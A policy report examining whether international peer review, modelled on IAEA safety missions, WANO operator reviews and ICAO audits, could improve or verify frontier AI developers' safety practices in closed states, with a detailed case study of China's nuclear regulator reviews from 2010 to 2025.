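# Can peer review secure AI safety practices inside closed states? Evidence from nuclear power and aviation

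## What peer review is and why closed states are a hard case

In safety-critical industries, peer review is an assessment of an organisation or regulator by practitioners from similar bodies, and it leads to recommendations rather than penalties. Nuclear plants and regulators have hosted such reviewers for decades, in China and Russia as well as in France and Canada. Civil aviation uses a stricter method, the international safety audit. A similar arrangement might work for artificial intelligence. Foreign governments want to know how carefully an AI company in a closed state tests and secures its most capable models, but the company wants to keep its models, code and plans secret.

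Peer review came out of medicine and the experimental sciences, where editors are believed to have first used it on manuscripts in 1752. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 law-review article by Washington, finds the same mechanism in every version of it. Someone defines a group of equals, and then pressure from those equals, together with public scrutiny, deters members from falling below the group's norms. A researcher who brings poor data to a board of colleagues earns their scorn and may later miss a promotion or a grant, without anyone having to issue a fine.

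Peer review differs from audit, inspection and verification. An audit checks something against a fixed list of requirements and produces findings or a score, as in a car's yearly roadworthiness test. An inspection is a visit by an official with legal power to enter and look, and often to order changes. A health inspector, for example, can walk into a restaurant kitchen unannounced and close it. Verification means gathering enough evidence to convince a party that does not trust the one under examination, as when a house buyer sends a surveyor to check a roof that the seller has called sound. Peer review is more like a surgeon from another hospital spending a week in the operating theatre and then telling the staff what she would do differently. Verification is an aim, while the other three are methods. An audit or an inspection can serve that aim, but it is much less clear whether a peer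 review can.

### Safety reviews and safeguards inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 within the United Nations system, runs both advisory reviews and verification, in separate departments and on separate legal bases.

The IAEA's safety reviews are advisory. *Supporting Member States*, an IAEA brochure on these services, lists 17 of them, including 14 peer reviews, and reports that more than 1,200 have been provided so far. All of them begin with a request from the state. A "peer" must have at least the expertise that the original work required and must have had no part in it. The review team gives the government a report with recommendations, and a follow-up mission later checks what the hosts have done about them. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security* page, the requesting party pays, although the agency's technical cooperation programme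 may help.

Washington says explicitly that these missions exist to help states apply accepted practice, not to verify compliance. Some teams have advised that it would be imprudent to keep a particular reactor running without improvements, but the decision still rested with the state. A 1960 document allowed the agency to send safety inspectors to some facilities under agreements with their governments, but no uninvited safety inspection ever took place, and a 1976 revision replaced "inspections" with "safety missions".

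Safeguards differ from peer review. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes them as technical measures the agency uses to verify independently that a state is meeting a legal obligation: not to misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its material with what they find on site, and the IAEA installs tamper-proof seals and cameras to monitor facilities between inspections. Each year the agency draws conclusions meant to assure other countries. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

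Iran's case shows both the value and the limits of a binding agreement. In June 2025 the Iranian parliament adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In a statement to its Board of Governors that September, the IAEA (2025) replied that a national law cannot create obligations for the agency and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force. The agency could not make the same argument to a government that stopped inviting safety reviewers, because no worldwide treaty requires governments to invite them. But even when an agreement gives inspectors a right to enter, they need the government's cooperation to get in, and the agency was still trying to restore Iran's cooperation when it made the statement.

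The strength of safeguards also varies with the state. IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* distinguishes comprehensive agreements, which apply to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, from voluntary offer agreements. China and Russia, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, have voluntary offer agreements, which let them choose which civilian facilities to offer. So even the part of the IAEA that does verification has never checked the great powers as thoroughly as it checks a country like Japan.

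Pressure for an international AI body continues. In September 2026, the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to set controls, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). But many arguments about an "IAEA for AI" conflate the agency's safeguards with its safety reviews. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed "something like an IAEA" that could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. Such a body would use the powers of safeguards to enforce safety standards, whereas the IAEA can impose its safety standards only on its own operations and on projects it assists.

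Critics also overlook the difference between the IAEA's safeguards and its safety reviews. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI is intangible and hard to contain, so IAEA-style safeguards and verification would fail. This may well be right about safeguards, but it doesn't apply to safety reviews, because a team that studies how a plant trains its operators doesn't need to account for nuclear material. An article in Lawfare likewise singles out monitoring and verification as what sets the IAEA apart from other international bodies.

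The research literature does not always distinguish nuclear safety from safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and found scholars invoking nuclear models for safety standards, monitoring, safeguards and verification alike. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) names the safety and safeguards roles separately, but all 24 tools it covers come from the Department of Safeguards.

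### Three organisations

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is made up of the companies and agencies that run nuclear plants. It has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors between them, and it carried out its first peer review in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation, with 193 member states. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) examines governments, not airlines, to assess whether each state has what ICAO calls the critical elements of a safety oversight system. USOAP is therefore an audit in the sense used here, and it is a useful comparison with peer review because states find it harder to ignore.

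| | Who examines whom | On what authority | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety review | Foreign experts and agency staff examine a plant or a regulator | The government's invitation | The government, which may agree to publish | Recommendations and usually a follow-up mission |
| IAEA safeguards | Agency inspectors check a state's nuclear material | A binding agreement with the state | The agency's member states; a yearly summary is public | A report to the Board of Governors, which can go to the UN Security Council |
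| WANO peer review | Staff of other operators examine a plant | Membership of the association | The operator and WANO, in confidence | Pressure from other operators and a return visit |
| ICAO audit | Auditors examine a state's aviation oversight | The state's commitments as an ICAO member | The public, at least for the scores | A corrective plan; in grave cases a published warning, after which other states may restrict its airlines |

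### Chernobyl

Before the 1980s most governments regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter, although they had accepted early on that the spread of nuclear weapons concerned everyone. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 began to change this, and in 1982 the IAEA launched its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme, which sends missions to single plants at their governments' request. States still refused anything binding. When the agency's experts drew up procedures for states to report accidents and help one another, governments accepted them only as guidelines.

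In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The plant was roughly 250 miles from the nearest foreign border, but its fallout reached much of Europe. Soviet authorities did not announce the accident until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The accident showed other countries that a closed state's safety failures could affect them, and that its government might not warn them in time.

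That September the IAEA's members approved two conventions, on early notification and on assistance, and 51 countries signed them within hours. The Soviet government, which had been reluctant to deal with the agency on safety, invited its Director General and its head of nuclear safety as the first foreign experts to assess the damage, and chose to give a detailed account of the accident at the agency. The agency conducted 13 OSART missions between 1983 and 1986, and ten in 1987 alone. Plant operators founded their own association, WANO, in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Washington notes that, despite this new openness, the Soviet Union and its allies later announced that they would continue with nuclear power and make only modest safety changes to Chernobyl-type reactors.

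The accident also brought the term "safety culture" into international use, through the IAEA's expert advisory group. It refers to the shared habits and priorities that decide whether people in an organisation put safety first and report problems. At an IAEA conference in 2016, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein defined it more briefly as "the way we do safety around here". The conference proceedings, *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety*, record that participants doubted whether the nuclear sector understands what culture means in this setting, and whether a concept that developed largely in English-speaking countries applies in other political systems. Participants also warned that fear of retribution, or deference to age and authority, can keep people from speaking openly. A visiting expert can read a plant's procedures in a few days, but will find it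 far harder to learn whether a shift supervisor would halt a test that the director wants finished.

### Closed states

In this report, a closed state is one where the press, courts, opposition and civil society cannot freely expose failures by officials or favoured firms. Such a state is a hard case for peer review because it can mostly suppress public scrutiny, one of the two pressures that Washington describes. The other, pressure from fellow professionals, still works, and a Russian plant manager may care a great deal about the opinion of a visiting French one. If reviewers in an open country miss a problem or tone it down, a journalist, union or court may still expose it, and an outsider can compare the accounts. In a closed state, the review may be the only independent examination, and the government has considerable influence over whom the reviewers meet and what the public reads afterwards.

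Some states are more closed than others. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries' political rights and civil liberties each year from 0 (least free) to 100 in its index *Freedom in the World*. In recent editions, North Korea has scored about 3, Belarus, China, Iran and Russia roughly 5 to 15, and the United Arab Emirates a little under 20. Firms and officials in free countries also hide failures, but more people there can expose them, and at less risk to themselves.

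States with low scores can differ widely in how they treat foreign reviewers. The Emirates, which were building their first nuclear plant, hosted five IAEA missions between 2012 and 2017, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International. The first was an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, which examines a country's nuclear regulator. Later missions covered nuclear material accounting, emergency preparedness, physical protection and plant operation. North Korea expelled its IAEA inspectors in 2009 and has had none since. Both states are closed by the definition above, but outsiders know far more about the Emirates' nuclear industry than about North Korea's.

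### What a review of AI developers would be about

Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety, a definition Hatz takes from earlier work on regulation. Frontier AI safety practice is what developers do to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, secure them against theft, monitor them for misuse after release and, if needed, withhold them. Some developers also publish a safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A peer reviewer would examine these practices, much as an OSART team examines how people run a plant, and would not try to certify that a model is harmless.

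Intrusive access exposes model weights, training code, data, unreleased research or sensitive sites to the reviewer. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to create it. Peer review is more awkward for AI than for nuclear power in this respect, because a reviewer who copies the weights has the model itself, while an engineer who visits a control room only learns something about the plant. A reviewer who reads the training code may also remember its most valuable parts. A review that needs such access will look to the host like an opportunity for espionage, and a government already worried about foreign rivals has strong reason to refuse it.

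### Two questions

To judge whether a review improved practice, one looks for changes that probably would not have happened without it, such as a repaired system, a regulator with more staff or a clearer law, or earlier advice that a follow-up team finds has been carried out. The host's motives matter little for this purpose. Secrecy also matters little, provided that the people who can fix the problem hear about it.

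Whether a review convinces a rival depends on what the reviewers would have seen if the host had been hiding something. If a careless developer could have arranged the same interviews, documents and demonstrations as a careful one, a distrustful government can learn very little from a favourable report, however competent and honest the reviewers were.

A review can succeed at improving safety practices and fail at informing foreign governments, or the reverse, and a design choice that helps with one can hurt the other. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, which helps them improve, but it leaves the foreign government with nothing to read. Publication gives that government a report but also gives the host a reason to coach its staff. Washington reports a suspicion that some states heed few of the recommendations because they want a favorable report more than they want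 advice. Such a state would be using the review to reassure outsiders while changing little about its practices.

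## IAEA missions: invited experts and the case of China's nuclear regulator

China has invited IAEA reviewers back several times while building more reactors than any other country, and a long public report describes how its nuclear regulator responded to their advice. Outsiders can therefore follow individual recommendations from one mission to the next and see what kind of evidence satisfied the reviewers.

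### From the invitation to the report

After a government requests a mission, IAEA staff meet the hosts to settle the scope, team size and practical arrangements. For the 2016 review of China's regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), they met in Beijing six months before the mission. The NNSA, then part of the Ministry of Environmental Protection, assessed its own progress and sent the reviewers the results and supporting documents in July. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016) lists 114 items of this material, from the state security law to a guide on volcanic hazards at reactor sites.

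Hosts do much of the work before the reviewers arrive. In some IAEA services, according to Washington, a plant first answers set questions about its own mishaps, such as why an event happened, why nobody prevented it and how to keep it from recurring. Staff must also translate documents into English and free colleagues to sit with the reviewers. Some governments have complained about the burden.

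An IAEA official usually recruits the team informally. About a third of the members come from the agency and the rest from plants, utilities and regulators elsewhere. An OSART expert typically has at least ten years' experience, ideally with the same type of reactor. The pool is so small that most candidates know or know of one another, and Washington (1997) reported that no state had ever turned down a nominee. Some reviewers return to the same country. Five of the 11 outside experts who checked China's progress in 2016 had served on the team that gave the original advice in 2010. Those five knew what the advice had meant, but they may also have wanted it to succeed.

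The visit lasts one to three weeks. Reviewers read documents, interview staff, watch people at work and compare what they find with IAEA safety standards. They write up their observations every day. In Beijing in 2016, the team first met on a Sunday, with the Chinese liaison officer present, and held its formal opening meeting with the NNSA on the Monday. It spent most of the time until Thursday on interviews and site visits, and the rest of the 12 days mainly on the report.

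The hosts also took part in that stage. They received a draft at the end of the first week, discussed its conclusions with the reviewers the following Monday, sent written comments on Tuesday and sat in while the team went through the text. On Wednesday evening the two sides discussed the executive summary, and on Thursday they held an exit meeting and a joint press conference. This routine suits an advisory service, because hosts can correct mistakes and are more likely to act on findings they have already accepted. But a foreign government reading the report cannot tell which sentences changed during this process.

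The government receives the final version about three months later and decides whether to publish it. According to the IAEA (2016), the Chinese authorities planned to release the executive summary of that year's report. The full text is now public too.

The last step is a return visit. Washington cites a commentator who wanted the IAEA to refuse any mission unless the state promised to let it return after a year or two to check whether its advice had been followed. Follow-up missions have since become a standard part of the OSART programme, usually within two years. Follow-ups to reviews of regulators can take longer, and China's came six years after the first mission.

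The IAEA's 1976 rules allowed it to send safety missions on its own initiative, but Washington found that as of 1997 it had never done so. There is no sign that this has changed since. Governments that wanted compulsory international controls failed to get them into the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

### Reviewing a plant and reviewing a regulator

OSART missions, which review single plants, rely heavily on people who have worked at a plant. IRRS missions rely on senior regulators, who examine the host regulator's work and the laws, money and staff that the government provides for it.

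In June 2025 an OSART team of 15 reviewers finished a 17-day visit to San'ao, on China's east coast, where China General Nuclear Power Group was building two reactors (IAEA, 2025). The team came before the plant loaded its first fuel, when mistakes are cheaper to fix. Its review included management, maintenance, training, radiation protection and emergency plans. The reviewers praised the plant's digital quality-control systems, but asked for better training in avoiding errors and a complete set of guidelines on severe accidents. They also asked the plant to make sure staff consistently follow written safety rules when working on or near live electrical equipment.

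That last recommendation suggests that someone on the team saw or heard of workers not following the rules. Reading the plant's procedures would be unlikely to reveal this, but experienced operators notice such everyday lapses because they have dealt with them at their own plants. Still, the IAEA warns that an OSART mission is not a regulatory inspection or a design review, and cannot replace an exhaustive assessment of the plant's safety.

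An IRRS team has less to watch, because a regulator's work consists largely of licences, rules and inspection reports, but it can go along on an inspection. In 2016 reviewers followed NNSA inspectors around a Beijing company that uses powerful radioactive sources to irradiate products. The inspectors worked through a detailed checklist on a tablet, and the team found them systematic and professional, though the inspectors knew that foreign regulators were watching. Team members also went to the Fuqing power plant, where, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulatory system must keep up with growth, says IAEA* (2016), they toured two working reactors and the building site of the first Hualong One, a Chinese design.

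### Three missions in fifteen years

China hosted an earlier type of regulatory review in 2000, with a follow-up in 2004. Its first IRRS mission came in 2010.

| | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of mission | Review of nearly the whole system | Follow-up, with a few added topics | Review of the whole system |
| Team | 22: 17 outside experts and 5 IAEA staff | 14: 11 outside experts and 3 IAEA staff | 24: 20 outside experts and 4 IAEA staff |
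| Reactors operating in China | 10 | 32 | 59 |
| New advice | 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions | 3 recommendations | 4 recommendations or suggestions named in the IAEA's announcement |
| Earlier recommendations closed | No total in the summary | 33 of 39 | No total in the announcement |

The reactor counts come from the IAEA and depend on when a new unit counts as operating. In 2016, World Nuclear News counted 35 reactors, while the IAEA counted 32.

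The 2010 team visited seven sites, including a power plant, a fuel factory, a hospital and a waste repository, and interviewed officials from other ministries and from the two big state nuclear companies. China was then planning for around 100 reactors by 2020. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People’s Republic of China* (2010) urged the government to pass a nuclear safety law, give the regulator more money and staff, and strengthen the regulator's ability to check companies' safety calculations for itself.

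Between 2010 and 2016, the regulator's headquarters staff for nuclear safety grew from 59 to 85, its regional offices from 100 people to 331, and its technical centre from 162 to 600. Its annual budget rose from 11 million to 45 million yuan. The team judged these resources adequate and closed its recommendation on them. But the number of operating reactors had also tripled, so on these figures China still had about 32 regulatory staff per operating reactor, and the same staff also had to oversee 24 reactors under construction.

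It is also hard to say how much of this growth the reviewers caused. In March 2011, eight months after the first mission, a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The follow-up report attributes the regulator's expansion partly to that accident and partly to the rapid growth of Chinese nuclear power. The 2010 recommendations probably helped officials decide where to spend new money, but the government would have had strong reasons to spend it anyway. The most tangible safety improvements in the follow-up report, such as flood barriers, mobile pumps and mobile power supplies, came from inspections that China ordered after Fukushima.

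The staffing problem returned in 2025. The IAEA (2025) reports that the third team discussed a staff shortage with its hosts, because so many new reactors were coming into operation. Its leader, Mark Foy, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, said China would need to recruit and train many more regulators in the coming years. The 2016 team was right to close the earlier staffing recommendation given the fleet at the time, but the fleet then nearly doubled, and the regulator needed more staff again.

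China was also slow to invite the next full review. The 2016 team had recommended holding it within ten years of the first, by 2020, but China hosted it in 2025. The pandemic may explain part of the delay, but the agency could not enforce its timetable in any case.

### How a recommendation gets closed

The 2016 team closed 30 of the 39 earlier recommendations because it judged that China had dealt with them effectively. It closed another three because China had made progress and the team was confident that it would finish, and it left six open. Of the 40 suggestions, the team closed 32 as done and six because it was confident that China would complete them, and left two open. In total, 85 per cent of the recommendations were closed within six years.

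That figure overstates China's progress, because at least two of the 30 "effectively addressed" recommendations were for changes that China had not yet made. One was for rules to ensure that companies could pay for the safe disposal of old radioactive sources. The IAEA team found that the regulator had made no such rules, but closed the item because a new recommendation would cover the subject. The other was for several authorities to work together on a guide to enforcement. The team closed it because a broader recommendation on coordination, which was still open, already covered it. Without these two, the share that China had fully carried out falls to 72 per cent at most.

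Many other closures rested on documents, some of them very new. The regulator published its management manual in August 2016, the month the reviewers arrived, and the team cited it in closing several items. A guideline on research reactors in long-term shutdown dated from the same month. Hosts often finish work just before an inspection, and the deadline does some good if it leads them to produce a useful manual. Writing rules is also a large part of a regulator's job, so a new rule is a real change in its work. But a team that arrives within weeks of publication cannot know whether anyone will follow the rule.

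At the Beilong waste repository in southern China, the regulator offered stronger evidence for one improvement than for another. The 2010 team had found that the operator kept no running total of the radioactive substances stored there. In 2016 the regulator produced detailed records for three waste packages and figures from the site's annual inventory, which is fairly good evidence that the operator had changed its practice. The 2010 team had also asked for better radiation monitoring of the controlled area. The regulator responded with a radiation protection plan dated July 2016 and a photograph of a contamination monitor, and the reviewers closed the item without revisiting the site. A photograph may be enough between colleagues who trust each other, but a distrustful government would want to know when the monitor was installed, whether it worked and whether staff used it.

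In another case, the regulator had built a system of safety indicators for power plants, and the reviewers saw that it was working and up to date. But the only procedure for acting on the indicators was an undated draft, and even after interviewing inspectors, the reviewers could not confirm that anyone applied detailed procedures. They still closed the suggestion, because the indicator programme existed.

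But the reviewers did not accept everything they were shown. In 2010 they were concerned that several authorities had overlapping duties to protect workers from radiation. Six years later the NNSA described meetings with the health authorities and produced a joint notice that divided up their roles. When the team visited the irradiation company in Beijing, however, it learned that a third body, the State Administration of Work Safety, had recently taken over some of these duties and was not coordinating its supervision with the NNSA. Another agency was evaluating the site each year and sending its reports to the company and the work-safety administration. The reviewers concluded that the overlap persisted and left two items open.

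This episode is the best evidence that an invited team can learn something its hosts' paperwork has not shown. The team learned it only by visiting a regulated company, where people could describe their own experience of being regulated. But sharing this information carried little risk. A manager who says that two government offices both send inspectors is making a familiar complaint. He would take a far greater risk by telling foreigners about a leak that his company had concealed.

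Some closures did reflect changed practice. The regulator had obtained software for checking reactor designs independently and had used it in reviewing two of them, although it still lacked suitable programs for several less common reactor types. It had also set up a shared database of inspection findings. The reviewers saw it in use but thought it should include all findings, not only the important ones. The missions left China with a larger regulator that had better tools and many more written rules, but it is much less clear how consistently its staff applied those rules.

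The 85 per cent also does not show whether China responds better or worse than other countries. Both the 2010 and 2016 reports warn readers not to compare numbers of recommendations between countries, because the numbers do not measure the quality of a regulator. The share of recommendations closed is not a fair comparison either. A country may close more because its recommendations were easier, its reviewers were more lenient, or it had six years to prepare instead of two. Since 1991 the IAEA has recorded OSART recommendations and follow-up results in a database, which can be used to track a plant's progress over time, but the same differences would distort a ranking of countries by the share they had closed.

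### The regulator's independence

A nuclear regulator needs enough independence to delay or stop a project that powerful people want. The IAEA's standards require above all that it be separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence its decisions, such as those that promote or operate nuclear power. They do not require it to be independent of the government as a whole. The 2010 team advised China to keep the NNSA inside the environment ministry, but to strengthen it and put a vice minister at its head.

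The team also asked for a law that would make operators chiefly responsible for safety. At the time, China regulated nuclear safety mainly through lower-ranking rules. In 2013 the NNSA sent a first draft to the National People's Congress, where a committee then wrote its own version. The 2016 reviewers read the NNSA's draft but could not see the latest text because it was not yet public. Their hosts assured them that it still contained the principles of an independent regulator, transparency, and the operator's prime responsibility for safety.

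Despite this assurance, the reviewers left open their recommendation to pass the law, since the legislature had not yet passed it. But they closed a related recommendation, on the operator's responsibility, because they were confident that the draft would become law. They also urged the government to make the regulator's independence explicit and to ensure that a separate atomic energy law would not weaken the regulator's powers. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which promotes the industry, was drafting that law.

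The confidence was justified. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017, and it took effect the following January. The law kept all three principles. Article 4 includes independent regulation among the principles of nuclear safety work, Article 5 gives operators full responsibility for safety, and a separate chapter covers public information and participation. The law matched the reviewers' advice, but they can't claim sole credit, because the regulator also wanted such a law and had asked the 2016 team to discuss how similar laws worked elsewhere.

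In 2025 the IAEA team praised China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, as a "capable and independent regulatory body". The NNSA was still part of a ministry, now called the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, and its administrator was a vice minister. The 2010 team had recommended this arrangement, so it is consistent with the 2025 verdict, but it shows how narrow that verdict is. In China the state owns the large nuclear companies, and the leaders who set targets for new reactors also appoint the regulator's superiors. A regulator can be properly separate from the industry and still be unable to defy those leaders.

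Better evidence would come from hard cases, such as a licence that the regulator refused to a favoured project or a reactor that it shut down against the owner's wishes. The 2016 report says that the NNSA refuses licences to facilities that fail to meet the rules, but gives no example at that point. The follow-up team also did not examine independence separately. Under the report's two headings on the subject, the reviewers noted only that the 2010 mission had made no findings. The 2010 mission had also made no findings on enforcement at nuclear power plants. A follow-up mission mostly checks earlier advice, so a subject that the first team passed over may go unexamined for years.

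Almost everything known about these missions comes from the IAEA and the regulator, and both had reasons to present them as a success. The agency wants governments to keep inviting it, and the regulator wants a good reputation at home and among the countries that buy Chinese reactors. World Nuclear News added a few facts of its own in 2016, but took its assessment of the regulator from the agency's announcement. The praise may well be deserved, since it came from experienced regulators from many countries who also criticised their hosts. But it isn't the independent confirmation that a court case, a press investigation or a leaked inspection report would provide.

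### Safety culture in 2016 and 2025

In 2010 the reviewers suggested that the NNSA make sure it had enough capacity to assess human factors and safety culture as the industry grew. By 2016 the regulator had issued a policy statement with two other government bodies, set up a division to study these issues, run a year-long campaign and sent experts to train plant staff. The review team closed the suggestion on the basis of "the various documents issued" and the new organisational structure.

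Nine years later, Foy credited China with promoting "a healthy nuclear safety culture". Yet his team also asked the regulator to establish and carry out a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture. Both statements can be true, since many plants may have good habits even if the regulator has no thorough way of checking for them. But the request makes the praise harder to rely on. Without such a programme, the regulator had no complete picture of safety culture across the industry, and a visiting team that covered every part of the system, from reactors to hospitals, in 12 days could hardly have formed one.

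The earlier team may have been right to close its suggestion, since it concerned the regulator's capacity to review safety culture and the 2025 request concerned a full programme of oversight. Still, a division, a policy statement and a campaign had not led to such a programme in nine years, and readers of the 2016 report could easily have taken "closed" to mean that the matter was settled.

Readers in China may have heard more about the praise than about the request. China Daily (2025), a state-owned newspaper, listed three of the four improvements in the IAEA's announcement: clearer plans for protecting people in an emergency, a documented process for planning inspections, and faster alignment with the agency's latest standards. It left out the fourth, a programme to oversee safety culture, though the omission may mean little because the newspaper presented the three as examples.

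## WANO reviews: confidential criticism among plant operators

After a mission, the IAEA usually announces at least some of the improvements its reviewers asked for. WANO, the operators' association, reviews plants in many of the same countries but publishes nothing about what its teams find at a particular plant. Outsiders learn the result only if the plant's operator discloses it, and they cannot check the operator's account.

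### How a review works

Rosenergoatom, the state company that operates Russia's nuclear plants, belongs to WANO alongside private American utilities. Membership is voluntary, but Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International that every commercial operator had joined. Members accept obligations that include hosting reviews.

Regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo organise the reviews, and a London office oversees them. Most operators belong to a nearby centre, but not all. The Atlanta centre works closely with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American industry's own safety body. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) says the centre also serves Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some plants in China. WANO's *Paris Centre* lists China General Nuclear Power Group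 as a member.

Reviewers compare each plant with WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, which describe how a well-run plant works. These set a standard of excellence above the legal minimum, so operators can expect criticism even if their plant breaks no rules.

Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003) give the fullest outside description of the procedure in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. They relied on WANO's documents and meetings with its staff in Paris, so they could not test how well the method worked at a plant. A full review covered ten subjects, including operations, maintenance, chemistry, training and fire protection. The team had a leader, a deputy and two reviewers for each subject, nearly all of them from other nuclear plants.

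A review took about three weeks. The team spent the first on training and getting to know the plant, and the second mostly watching people work. Almost every evening, the reviewers discussed what they had seen. If one reported an unlabelled valve, for example, his colleagues would ask "so what?" and he had to explain how it could affect safety. The team met plant staff daily to check that it had recorded the facts correctly. In the third week, it grouped its observations into broader findings and drafted a report. A senior outsider joined that week to check that the members understood and agreed on the issues they were raising.

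The leader presented the final report to the plant manager and the company's chief executive. It listed strengths that other plants could copy and "areas for improvement", meaning gaps between the plant's performance and WANO's standard. The same leader usually returned about a year later to see what the plant had done about the gaps.

WANO treated the plant manager as the customer. This was sensible, since he had to carry out most of the improvements, but it also gave the review team a reason to be tactful. Reviewers could not criticise individuals in writing, and the team leader was supposed to soften blunt statements, even though no outsider would read the report.

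### Reforms after Fukushima

In February 2010, WANO told its members that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one review. Thirteen months later, a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi. At the time, WANO's reviews did not cover a plant's design or its ability to survive hazards worse than those it was designed for. A team could therefore have done its job perfectly at Fukushima without asking whether the sea wall was high enough. WANO's managing director later asked the audience at a summer school in Oxford to discuss whether WANO had failed (Felgate, 2012, *Post-Fukushima WANO*).

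WANO had by then set up a commission of 14 senior industry figures, including executives from Russia, Ukraine and China. WANO's members unanimously backed the commission's recommendations at a meeting in Shenzhen in October 2011. WANO described the results in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

| | Before Fukushima | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant reviews | Every six years | Every four years |
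| Follow-up | Usually one to one and a half years later | Two years after the review |
| Reviews of company headquarters | Not required of every member | Every six years |
| Overall rating | None | A confidential number for each plant |
| Plant design | Outside the review | Reviewers check how staff manage safety features, but do not judge the design itself |

The headquarters reviews, which WANO calls corporate peer reviews, examine how a company governs and monitors its plants and handles staffing and communications. They are needed because a plant manager can't fix a problem caused by head office cutting the budget. By 2018 every member had hosted at least one.

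WANO gives the company's chief executive the rating, a number that compares the plant's safety performance with the rest of the industry's. Prozesky called this a "hard measure" that would make members more accountable. A busy executive may skim a long list of technical gaps but will probably notice if his plant is near the bottom. But only the executive has to act on the rating, and he can keep it private.

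WANO also used its reviews to check that members had followed its advice. After Fukushima it required every operator to take urgent precautions, such as preparing for a long loss of electrical power, and to report any gaps. Review teams then inspected the results on site. When asked whether the new system would have caught the problems at Fukushima, Prozesky said only that WANO would have "a better chance now".

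### The case for secrecy

Prozesky defended confidentiality by arguing that reviewers need staff to speak frankly about what goes wrong. He said WANO's reports are deliberately hard-hitting, and that publishing them would end the trust that makes them possible. Wahlström and colleagues made a similar argument by comparing WANO with the IAEA, whose results often become public in some form. They thought this often led to "a quite diplomatic report".

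If a maintenance manager admits that his crews skip a tedious test, and the regulator or a newspaper hears of it, the company could face a fine or a hostile headline. If only other operators hear of it, he may get useful advice from someone who has had the same problem.

But secrecy protects a company from outsiders much better than it protects employees from the company. WANO's report goes to the plant manager and the chief executive, who are often the people a worker most fears. In February 2012, South Korea's Kori 1 reactor lost all alternating-current power for 12 minutes during a refuelling outage. According to Felgate, the station manager hid this from both the regulator and his own headquarters. WANO's promise not to publish could not have removed his reason to hide it from his superiors. The promise may help even less in a closed state, where an employee who embarrasses a powerful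 manager has few places to turn for help.

Published reviews can also be harsh. In the 1990s, a review of all of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in Canada led the company to shut several of them for long periods, and the full text went online. Wahlström and colleagues cite this case themselves. It counts against the idea that reviewers can be frank only in private, though it doesn't show that most companies would be so open.

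Prozesky also argued that the public does not need to see WANO's reports because they deal with excellence, while national regulators already enforce minimum standards. That argument holds if the regulator is competent and free to act. Where it is neither, WANO's report may be the frankest existing account of a plant's weaknesses, and people living nearby will never see it.

### What outsiders can learn

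In July 2026, Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, announced the result of a WANO review of the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant in the Russian Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) reports that 13 people from WANO's Moscow Centre spent two weeks there. Rosatom said they found fewer areas for improvement than a team had in 2022, and the plant's director said the findings put it on a par with Russia's best plants.

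This may be true, but fewer findings could also mean that the second team was more lenient or looked at different things. Rosatom did not say how many findings there were or what they concerned. The director of a plant with serious problems could have made the same announcement, and WANO could hardly have contradicted him without breaking its promise of confidentiality.

The first review of Belarus's nuclear plant in normal operation, in March 2025, was just as hard to interpret. The Belarusian NPP (2025) reported that the experts praised the condition of its equipment, its safety culture and its openness. It named three practices that other plants could copy, including how it looks after hydraulic structures in winter. It said the team also proposed improvements, but not what they were.

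Wahlström and colleagues suggested, as a compromise, that WANO publish some summary information and keep the details secret. A summary might give the number of serious findings and how many the plant had dealt with by the follow-up visit. This would tell outsiders more than they know now without exposing any individual. But the researchers feared that publicity would lead plants to compete for good results, and they advised WANO to avoid anything that looked like a ranking. WANO has since introduced a rating but kept it private, and World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) still describes WANO as operating with "strict confidentiality".

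### INPO and its levers

American utilities founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and WANO later modelled its reviews on INPO's. INPO also keeps its findings confidential, but it can put more pressure on a weak plant than WANO can.

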